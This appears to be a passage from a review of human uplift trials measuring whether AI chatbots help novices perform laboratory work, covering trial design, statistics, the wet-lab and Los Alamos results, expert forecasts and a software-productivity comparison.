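Long trials are hard to fit around product launches. Righetti reports that the wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers released four new leading models while it ran. He suggests running such trials about twice a year, on several models at once, and using them to check the faster written tests.

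### Endpoints and partial progress

A trial's endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge it. Hong and colleagues' main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Each task also had an easier milestone.

Experts also set the pass marks, and if a mark is too high, both groups fail. On the second day, Hong and colleagues relaxed the rule for moving on from the first task because so few people were passing. After the trial, but before the analysts knew who had been in which group, the team also lowered the pass mark for one core task to match what its own staff could achieve with the supplies participants had received. The correction was fair, but a rehearsal under identical conditions might have made it unnecessary.

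An ordered list of steps lets researchers measure the progress of participants who never finish. Hong and colleagues recorded the furthest step each participant reached and analysed it with a proportional-odds model, which compares the two groups' odds of getting past each step and summarises the comparisons in a single ratio. This method distinguishes people who fail at step 3 from people who fail at step 9, so it gets more information from the same number of participants than counting finishers does.

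Each step on the list must be a true prerequisite for the steps after it. If people can do step 3 at any time, a participant who has completed step 6 but not step 3 has no clear place on the list. Splitting an easy step in two does little harm because the model uses only the order of the steps, though it would change a coverage score. If the data show many participants stuck between two steps that look easy to connect, the experts have probably left something out.

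However, AI can help more people reach the intermediate steps without helping more of them finish. Suppose 100 beginners in each group try to bake sourdough. With a search engine, 40 get as far as shaping the dough and 10 bake a good loaf. With AI, 70 get as far as shaping and 10 bake a good loaf. The AI's instructions may have helped people with the planning without giving them a feel for the dough. The early steps may also have filtered out the people least likely to succeed later, so the extra 30 who reached shaping with AI were weaker bakers on average. In this example, the odds ratio is 3.5 for reaching the shaping step and 1 for finishing, so a single ratio for the whole procedure would not describe either result.

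If a trial splits a task into parts and gives every participant sound materials at the start of each one, researchers can see which parts are difficult but not how often an unnoticed early mistake ruins the final result.

### Blinding the assessors

Assessors who know which group a participant was in may unintentionally mark more generously. In the wet-lab trial, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected samples under code names and shuffled the groups' samples together. Instruments then did much of the measuring.

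Written plans need human judges, so experts' errors affect the marks directly. Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical experts and two specialists in attackers' methods mark each plan without knowing which group its author was in. They called in another expert when two marks differed by 3 or more on an 11-point scale, or by 30 or more on a percentage scale. That rule does not catch mistakes the judges share. If every judge overlooks a missing step, a fluent plan that omits it will score well. Judges may also recognise a chatbot's prose, in which case they are not fully blinded.

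### Three ways to state the result

Suppose 20 of 100 beginners succeed in mending a puncture when they can use a search engine, and 30 of another 100 succeed when they can also use AI.

- The risk difference is 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points.
- The risk ratio is 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5.
- The odds ratio compares successes with failures in each group: (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) ≈ 1.7.

"Risk" is a medical term for the chance of an outcome, even a good one. The risk difference is usually the most useful figure for policy because it gives how many more people succeed out of a given number who try. A risk ratio of 1.5 could describe a rise from 2% to 3%, which is one extra success in 100 attempts. The odds ratio is convenient in statistical models, but it is always further from 1 than the risk ratio when the groups differ, so readers who mistake it for a risk ratio will overestimate the effect.

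### The analysis plan

Researchers should choose their analysis before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick whichever comparison looks best. Hong and colleagues planned to count everyone they had assigned to a group, including people who later dropped out. Leaving out the dropouts could make the comparison misleading, because beginners may quit when they are failing, and AI may affect how many quit.

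Gupta and colleagues also decided in advance how large an effect would matter. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and amount to at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with AI from the start and when they used AI to revise one they had written without it. Extra time could explain some of any improvement in the revision test, because the people who revised with AI had a second day to work on their plans and no group had a second day without AI.

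Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal statistical testing suits these studies, because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record each mistake and how AI contributed to it. Their argument is strong for a pilot of ten people. If four of five participants succeeded with AI and one of five succeeded without it, the difference would not be significant in a standard one-sided test. But a developer deciding on safeguards also needs to know how often AI makes the difference between failure and success, which detailed descriptions of a few people cannot show.

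### How many participants

The sample size depends on how many people researchers expect to succeed in each group. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. They planned a one-sided 5% test, which would wrongly report a benefit about 5% of the time if AI made no difference. They wanted 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the benefit if it was as large as they expected. With p₁ and p₂ as the two success rates, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

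n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The figures 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution values for the 5% test and the 90% power. With the expected rates, n is about 72. A common variant of the formula gives 75, the figure Hong and colleagues report.

Only 6.6% of the control group finished. The next table shows how many people a trial would need at that completion rate if AI multiplied the odds of success by as much as the designers had assumed, and if it only doubled them.

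| | As planned | Harder task, same odds ratio | Harder task, odds ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 18.8% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Success with AI | 40.4% | 17.1% | 12.4% |
| Odds ratio | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2 |
| People needed per group | 72 | 157 | 436 |

Misjudging the difficulty alone more than doubles the required sample. With about 76 people in each group, the trial could still have detected a rise from 6.6% to 40%. But Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so a result of "no significant difference" could not rule out a doubling. The 6.6% is also uncertain, since it represents five people out of 76. Even if the true rate were 14.5%, near the top of the plausible range, detecting a doubling of the odds would take about 230 people per group.

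The expected rates came from pilot simulations of the three tasks, in which the control group's chances of success were 53%, 58.5% and 42%. Multiplying these gives a 13% chance of succeeding at all three. The designers estimated 18.8% because they assumed that people who succeeded at one task would be more likely to succeed at another. The estimate for the first task was about right, so the error was mainly in the other two.

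Small errors in experts' estimates compound when a person has to pass every task. If experts believe that beginners have a 55% chance at each of three tasks, and the true figure is 40%, they will expect 17% to finish when only 6% will. An expert who has forgotten what used to go wrong can easily make an error of that size. Hong and colleagues conclude that the work was considerably harder for novices than "expert consultation and pilot testing suggested", and recommend larger pilots or longer trials.

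A full-length pilot with 20 novices and no AI would have been expensive but informative. If the true completion rate was 6.6%, the chance that at most one novice would finish was about 62%. If it was 18.8%, the chance was only 9%. A cheaper safeguard is to check the overall completion rate partway through the trial, without looking at the groups separately, and recruit more people if it is too low.

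Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a different rule of thumb, in which the size of the AI group is about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group needs 100 people. The rule is simple but hard to justify, because how readily someone gives up is weak evidence of how often AI leads to success. If AI led to success 1% of the time, a group of 100 would still have about a 37% chance of containing no successes.

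### What practitioners' interviews leave out

Much of this design knowledge is unwritten because security and commercial secrecy keep details out of published reports, so Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they sort the answers into nine challenges and nine possible solutions. The challenges are incomplete routes, changing models, contamination, uneven AI skill, choosing a control condition, recruiting the right people, participants' expectations of AI, poor documentation, and applying results to later models. The solutions include using staggered product launches as natural experiments and trying out a task on AI agents before people attempt it.

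The interview study of expert know-how has the weaknesses of its method. Only 16 of the 53 people approached took part, and only one of those 16 worked at an AI company. The researchers found many of the interviewees by asking others for names, so the accounts may come from people who already share ideas. Two people labelled each transcript, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes and relied on memory. However, they began with each practitioner's most recent study, which should have produced better evidence than questions about trials in general.

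The list of nine challenges omits misjudged difficulty and small samples, although some interviewees mentioned the need for tasks of appropriate difficulty. Paskov and colleagues say they left out statistical validity because practitioners' problems were not about it. But they conducted the interviews in July and August 2025, while the wet-lab trial was running into exactly this problem. The questions may partly explain the omission, since the interviewers asked for challenges specific to AI, and small samples are a problem in every field. Interviewees whose trials were still under way also could not yet know how many people would finish.

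## What trials of hands-on performance found

In the wet-lab trial, four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the result surprised many experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and most of them had also expected AI to help more than it did.

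The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The trial gives no good reason to think that AI made novices worse, and it counts against a very large benefit, but it provides little evidence about anything in between.

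Cheating in the control group does not seem to explain the result. Only four of its 76 participants admitted to using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and Hong and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they excluded those four.

The result also reflects the models available in mid-2025. Participants started in late June with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to make much difference.

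### Results for each task

The five tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The first was micropipetting, which every participant had to attempt before starting the others. The core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and multiplying), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production (making a harmless virus). The last was RNA quantification.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
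|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the main endpoint. This can happen because the endpoint counts only people who completed the whole sequence. Judging from the percentages, 14 people with AI succeeded at virus production and 12 at molecular cloning, but only four did both. In the internet group, nine succeeded at virus production and 14 at cloning, and five did both. The result on the main endpoint therefore depended almost entirely on how many people happened to succeed at both of these hard tasks. It hardly reflects performance at cell culture, since ten times as many people succeeded at that as finished the whole sequence.

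AI seems to have helped most with cell culture. The rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

The second comparison is weaker than it looks. In the full trial, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without, a gap of 11. Among regular attenders, the numbers were 51 and 40, also a gap of 11. Leaving out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions made both groups smaller, so the same gap was a larger share of each. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI made no difference to any of them and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one came out significant at the 5% level. AI probably helps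 with cell culture, but another trial would have to confirm it.

People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and needed fewer attempts. The average includes everyone up to the end of the trial, with those who never succeeded counted as still waiting on the last day. The six-day difference therefore partly reflects the higher success rate in the AI group, and doesn't measure how much sooner each successful person finished. Participants could also work on several tasks at once, so the timing of one task depends partly on what else they chose to do.

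### The task that was easier than expected

More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture with neither a mentor nor a chatbot. People usually learn from a mentor how to keep their work free of contamination and how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues write that this success rate was much higher than anticipated and challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge would make the task hard.

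The result was surprising mainly because of the mistaken assumption that a skill usually taught by a mentor must be a high barrier. It was less surprising given the trial's own planning, since the pilot simulations had been about right for this task.

This supports Jia and colleagues' view that a determined beginner can learn routine laboratory technique fairly quickly. But participants had good conditions for acquiring tacit knowledge, so the result does not show that the technique requires little of it. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with sound materials, could try as often as they liked, and submitted samples that an instrument measured. Both groups also watched many videos, which can show some of what a mentor would demonstrate.

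AI's largest apparent benefit was in cell culture, the task that experts associated with touch and judgement. It did not visibly improve final success at molecular cloning, which includes a good deal of computer work. These results fit poorly with a simple account in which AI helps with facts but not with hands-on work. According to Hong and colleagues, participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but struggled in molecular cloning, where the models had to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials.

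### The pooled estimate

Because so few people passed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues decided, after seeing the results, to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. The model includes a skill level for each participant and allows AI's effect to differ between tasks, but assumes that these effects are similar. A clear result in one task therefore influences the estimate for a task with few successes.

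From this model, they estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a new task of the same general kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) If 20% of novices would succeed at the new task without AI, the estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with it, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

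The figure of 1.42 applies to a single task. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is well above the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model includes the AI group's better results on individual tasks and attributes most of the group's shortfall on the whole sequence to chance. That is reasonable for a difference of one person, but the estimate is less convincing to a reader who doubts that AI affects molecular cloning and cell culture in similar ways.

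Hong and colleagues conclude that the result probably rules out effects larger than about 2.6-fold. This is evidence against claims that the chatbots of 2025 had turned beginners into competent laboratory workers. However, the limit applies only to the average for participants like these. A few people who were unusually good at using AI could have gained much more without moving the average far, and a threat model may be about those people.

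### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had the higher completion rate on every step except the final step of molecular cloning.

Results at the 22 steps are linked, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already passed the first five. An early lead therefore tends to persist. If AI made no difference, the chance of one group leading on at least 21 steps would be higher than the figure for independent steps, which is about five in a million. It is more accurate to treat the results as four comparisons, one for each task. Analysed that way, the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

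The count also depends on which steps the researchers chose to monitor. Active Site's summary shows the AI group ahead on 16 of 17 steps, presumably because it divides the tasks differently. The team had set one milestone for each task before the trial, and the AI group was ahead on all of them except virus production, where it was slightly behind.

Still, the evidence that AI helped people get started is fairly good. More of the AI group began each task, and they submitted their first requests for materials sooner. This would matter if beginners who would otherwise give up at the planning stage went on to finish. Hong and colleagues think people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. In molecular cloning, though, the AI group's lead had disappeared by the end. Other researchers read the participants' notebooks, which helped explain why.

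### What the notebooks showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the AI group's work on molecular cloning. The reanalysis examined a decision that came before the hands-on work, in which participants had to pick the right components from a supplied set and choose a suitable method for assembling them. Somebody with the necessary knowledge could do this at a desk.

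Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed. Manual skill therefore looked like the main obstacle, since nearly everyone seemed to have known what to do but most had been unable to do it.

The requests were a poor record of what people had decided. Many participants had asked for several components, only some of them correct, so requesting the right ones didn't show that they knew which to use. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person's decision based on what their notebook showed they had used in their last attempt. By that measure, 27 people had used a wrong combination, and another four had used the right combination but the wrong method. Only 29 had tried something that could have worked.

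The next table sets out what follows from the two ways of coding.

| | Coded by what people requested | Coded by what they used |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made an unworkable choice | 4 | 31 |
| Made a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |
| Share of the 48 failures that followed a workable choice | 92% | 35% |

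The last row shows that 44 of the 48 failures came after a correct decision under the original coding, so inexperience with hands-on work seemed to explain almost all of them. Under the new coding, only 17 did, and the other 31 people could not have succeeded however skilfully they worked. The original measure lacked construct validity, and nobody could have found this from the success rates alone.

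Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as 41%". The hedge is needed because the 41% describes only the 29 people who had already made a workable choice. They may have been more careful, more able or better at using AI than the rest, which would also help at the bench. If all 60 people had made a workable choice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. The true number would probably have been lower, because the other 31 were a less select group. The rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people, and the data are compatible with anything from about 26% to 59%.

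Coding participants by their last attempt may also exaggerate the role of bad decisions. Participants usually stop once they succeed, while those who fail try something else. For example, a participant might use the right components, spoil the attempt through clumsiness, conclude that the components were wrong and switch to others. The last entry in his notebook would show a wrong choice, even though clumsiness caused the first failure. Coding every attempt would show how often this happened.

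These counts also don't establish that AI was worse than a search engine at this step, because they cover only the AI group. A comparison would need the same recoding for people who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but the recoding showed that requests are an unreliable guide. The internet group may have made just as many bad choices, in which case AI failed to help where it should have.

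The evidence that bad advice contributed to the wrong choices comes from the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already reported that they often recommended the wrong materials. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Beginners can't easily spot such errors, so they follow the advice, fail days later and may well blame their own technique.

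SecureBio is not neutral, since Jia and colleagues had already argued while there that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people think. But the recoding relies on a simple question, whether the combination in the notebook could have worked, which leaves less room for opinion than judging somebody's skill would.

Rodriguez and colleagues also claim that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much less well. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. Their evidence for this is a comparison showing that the models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. They did not have new participants work in a laboratory with the newer models.

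That comparison is informative about the step they studied, because the models' answers can be checked against a known right answer. It is a weaker guide to the next trial. Reviewing the old models' mistakes will show which ones the new models have stopped making, but it may miss mistakes that only the new models make. A better first answer would also have changed the rest of the conversation, so the old transcripts can't show what a participant would have asked next. And the 17 people who failed after a workable choice might still have failed with perfect advice about components.

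### The Los Alamos pilot

The other published trial in a physical laboratory is much smaller. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes it as part of a collaboration with OpenAI to lay the groundwork for safeguards. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's 2024 model o1.

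Romero-Severson and colleagues report the outcome for each person, so it is possible to see how much depends on the choice of endpoint.

| Endpoint | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Chance alone would produce a difference at least as favourable to AI as the one in the first row (20% against 60%) about one time in four. In the other rows, the groups differ by one person. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small for statistically significant results and say only that the outcome is consistent with uplift.

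Some of the improvement between the first and second rows may be due to the expert who helped participants when they got stuck. The participants were also employees of a national laboratory, who may be better than most people at following technical instructions even if they have no wet-lab experience.

In the pilot, nearly everyone passed the first day, and everyone who reached the third day passed it, so most of the failures happened on the second. One person in each group completed all three days and passed every visible check, but turned out not to have made the product. Progress through the steps therefore should not be treated as success.

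The observers also saw advice fail in ways that a written test would not reveal. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that had voice and video, the model confidently told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting and ended up relying on text. Even a correct answer can slow down a beginner who can't tell which parts of it matter. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the problem of invented buttons, but its answers were so long that people lost time sifting through them.

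### Tests of newer models

No public trial has measured how well novices perform in a physical laboratory with the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies as very small, short or both. These include work reported by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Newer studies of laboratory work each lack novice participants, a comparison group or physical experiments.

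*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 experiments, they reduced the cost of making a test protein from the previous best of $698 per gram to $422. Scientists chose the problem and set the limits, GPT-5 designed the experiments in detail, and robots carried them out.

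This shows that suggestions from GPT-5, a 2025 model, can improve a real laboratory result when skilled people frame the task and machines do the physical work. It does not measure uplift, because no comparable team did the same work without GPT-5. The largest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and data analysis tools. The scientists also improved some of their materials in that round, so it is impossible to tell how much GPT-5 contributed. The project also gave GPT-5 thousands of accurate measurements to learn from, whereas a novice at a bench can give it only a description and perhaps a photograph.

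A company test from September 2026 comes closer to testing the kind of judgement a novice would need from a chatbot. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents all the information that had been available at the time, and asked them what to do next. It marked each answer on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

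The score is a little hard to interpret, because a laboratory's decision is not always the only good one and each agent attempted each task only once. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues deliberately did not tell them which part of the evidence mattered, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the agents had the knowledge. An experienced scientist would give an agent that hint without thinking about it, while a novice would not know that it was needed.

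### Why written scores and bench results differ

In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI raised novices' scores on SecureBio's virology test from about 5% to 28%. In the wet lab, AI of roughly the same generation made no detectable difference to whether participants completed the whole sequence. Low statistical power, missing manual skill, wrong advice and poor prompting could each explain part of this gap, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

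The laboratory trial had too little statistical power to detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues put its chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of success at only 73%. But across all of Zhang and colleagues' written tests, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four. If it had done the same for the odds of completing the core tasks, the share of participants who finished would have risen from about 7% to 23%, and the trial would have had roughly a 90% chance of detecting the rise. Answering a question is different from completing a workflow, so the two ratios would not necessarily match. Still, the trial was large enough to detect an effect about the size of the written one, so its sample size cannot fully explain the gap between the written and laboratory results.

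Lack of manual skill was the favourite explanation when the result came out, and it certainly accounts for some of the failures, but it was probably not the main obstacle. In molecular cloning, seventeen people with AI made a workable choice and still failed, and some of them presumably made manual errors. However, about four in five novices passed the micropipetting task, which is almost purely manual, and most passed cell culture. Success rates on those tasks should have been lower if lack of manual skill were the main obstacle.

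Wrong advice is the explanation with the most direct evidence, at least for molecular cloning. People failed at a step that required no manual skill, and the transcripts contain bad recommendations. This is a problem for written tests because Hong and colleagues had selected the models partly for their scores on written questions about cloning. The models could answer experts' questions about cloning and still mislead beginners who were doing it. The evidence is much weaker for the other tasks, for which nobody has published a similar reanalysis. Failure rates in virus production and RNA quantification were just as high, and the causes are largely unknown.

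Poor prompting is hard to separate from wrong advice, because a model often guesses when it isn't given the relevant facts. Rodriguez and colleagues expected the models to choose the right components if given enough context, which many beginners may not have known to provide. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and 40% never uploaded an image. In his post for METR (2026), Righetti points out that such a trial measures a model's ability and its users' ability together, so it may understate how much the model could help people who had learned to use it well.

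Hong and colleagues found no sign of this. People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. However, people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, which would hide a benefit from asking. Hong and colleagues also ran this analysis only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks. Participants got usable instructions for cell culture without much difficulty. Skilful prompting may matter far more in molecular cloning, where a good answer depended on giving the model the right information.

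The trial's implications for newer models depend on why the novices failed. If they lacked physical skills, model improvements would change little until the models could teach those skills. If the advice was wrong, the next release could make the result obsolete, and the reanalysis suggests that part of it already is. If the novices asked poor questions, uplift could grow without a new model, as people got used to chatbots or as developers wrote software that prompted beginners for missing information.

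A trial could separate these explanations by adding two groups. Everyone would attempt the same harmless task, such as baking a two-day sourdough loaf. The first group would have a search engine, and the second would also have AI. The third would have a search engine and a plan checked by an experienced baker. The fourth would have AI and a baker beside them who rewrote their questions but gave no advice. If the third group did much better than the second, bad advice would be the most likely obstacle. If the fourth did much better than the second, the problem would be the participants' questions. If most people in the third group still produced flat loaves, they would lack knowledge that neither the plan nor the search engine had given them.

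## Forecasts and self-ratings compared with measured results

Hands-on trials rarely fit into product launch schedules, so developers often have to rely on opinions about a new model. Specialists estimate how much it would help a beginner, and users report how much it helped them. Researchers can check these opinions only if someone records them and later measures the outcome. The wet-lab trial was one of the few chances to do this in biology.

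### Forecasts of the wet-lab trial

In August 2025, near the end of the trial, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute. Parry and colleagues then surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the institute. Each predicted what share of the novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. The table compares their median answers with the trial designers' assumption and the result.

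| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the result.

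The virologists' largest mistake was about novices without AI. They expected 30% of them to finish, more than four times the actual share. They were more cautious than the others about AI itself. Going from 30% to 40% multiplies the success rate by 1.3, about what Hong and colleagues later estimated from their pooled model. The superforecasters expected AI to double the rate, and did better overall because they expected so few novices to finish at all. If the survey had asked only how much AI would multiply success, the virologists might have looked like the best judges. (The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide, because it may not match what any individual forecaster had in mind.)

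With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups are uncertain. None of the four statistical comparisons Parry and colleagues made between groups was significant at the 5% level. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group (p = 0.065). These tests compare averages, while the published forecasts are medians, so a few extreme answers could affect the test results without changing the published figures. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts many times, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples.

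Another result makes the virologists' poor showing less likely to be chance. Parry and colleagues scored everybody on 12 questions about the trial. Of the 15 most accurate people, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the chance of finding no virologists among the 15 would be about 1.5%. But this calculation tests a pattern that was already visible in the data, and the 12 questions all concern one trial, so somebody who misjudged its difficulty would have got many of them wrong.

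The trial's result is also imprecise. In the internet group, five of 76 novices finished, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, so the overall forecast of 12% may not have been far wrong. In the AI group, four of 77 finished, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. Each of the three groups of forecasters gave a median forecast above that, so all three overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI.

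### Why experts misjudge beginners

*The Curse of Expertise* (Hinds, 1999) describes one likely reason that experts misjudge how novices will perform. In two experiments, people with different amounts of experience predicted how long novices would take to complete an unfamiliar task, such as using a mobile phone, which few people then owned. The experts underestimated the time and predicted it less accurately than people with moderate experience did. Techniques meant to correct the bias did little to improve the experts' predictions.

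Anderson's account of practice would explain this, since a phlebotomist whose steps have merged may no longer remember how many things she once had to get right, while someone who learned last year still remembers the veins that rolled away. Experts who omit steps when describing a procedure are therefore also likely to underestimate its difficulty, so an evaluator who asks them for a description and a difficulty estimate will not get two independent pieces of evidence.

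Hinds's result fits the virologists' forecasts, but does not prove that the virologists made the same mistake. They may have been thinking of students they had taught, who had a supervisor to ask. They may also have had less practice than superforecasters at expressing a belief as a percentage. Hong and colleagues mention that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies. That could explain why people expected too much of AI, but not why they expected too much of novices without it.

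The planning of the wet-lab trial suggests that experts don't always err in the same direction by about the same amount, so an evaluator may not be able to correct for the curse of expertise. The next table compares the pilot simulations with the results for the three core tasks. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| | Success without AI, expected | Success without AI, observed | Gain from AI, expected | Gain from AI, observed |
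|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | +5 | +14 |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | +27 | −3 |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | +21 | +6 |

The designers expected molecular cloning to be the easiest of the three tasks and the one in which AI would help most. Instead, cell culture was by far the easiest and showed the largest gain. None of the observed gains was statistically significant, so their order might differ in another trial, but a true gain of 27 points in molecular cloning is very hard to reconcile with the data. Subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would have made the one for cell culture less accurate.

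### What the participants thought

Hong and colleagues also compared the novices' views of AI in week 2 and week 8. Novices who had only the internet became more confident that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less confident that it was helping. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limitations and not to the tasks becoming harder.

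The novices without AI, much like the forecasters, were guessing about a tool they could not try, and people who are stuck can easily imagine that the missing tool would have solved their problem. The novices with AI had seen the models fail, but they could not observe how they would have done without AI, so their disappointment doesn't measure the effect of AI either. Some of them could have been benefiting from AI on cell culture, where it may have helped, even as they lost faith in it.

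Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This does not show that video helped more than AI overall, because people with AI split their time among models from three companies, and YouTube was compared with each model separately. Both groups also had YouTube, so if it helped them equally, it added nothing to the measured uplift. The rating is more useful for designing the control group. Blocking video sites would remove that group's best source of help, and the measured uplift might then include help that YouTube would have provided.

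### Developers who thought they were faster

A trial in software development compared more closely what people believe about AI with what it does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which METR ran with 16 developers working on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

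| | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that they had needed about 80 minutes with it, but they had actually needed about 119.

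The measured times came from the developers' own records, which the researchers could check against screen recordings. The developers could report their hours but not the difference AI had made, because no task was done both with and without it. They also forecast the length of each task fairly well, though they were wrong about whether AI would shorten the work. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not.

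Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have thought it also took less time, although the evidence for this is unclear. Developers also reported that the models did not use important tacit knowledge about the project, such as an experienced contributor's knowledge of which odd-looking code everybody else depends on. The slowdown might not appear in new or unfamiliar projects, where the developer lacks that knowledge too.

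People also sometimes underrate their gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares Becker and colleagues' trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Participants in the Copilot trial completed a small, standardised task 56% faster with the tool, but estimated their gain at about 35%. Whether people overrate or underrate their gain may depend on the task, so an evaluator cannot correct self-ratings simply by lowering them all.

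The measured slowdown is also out of date. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval for the change in time −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

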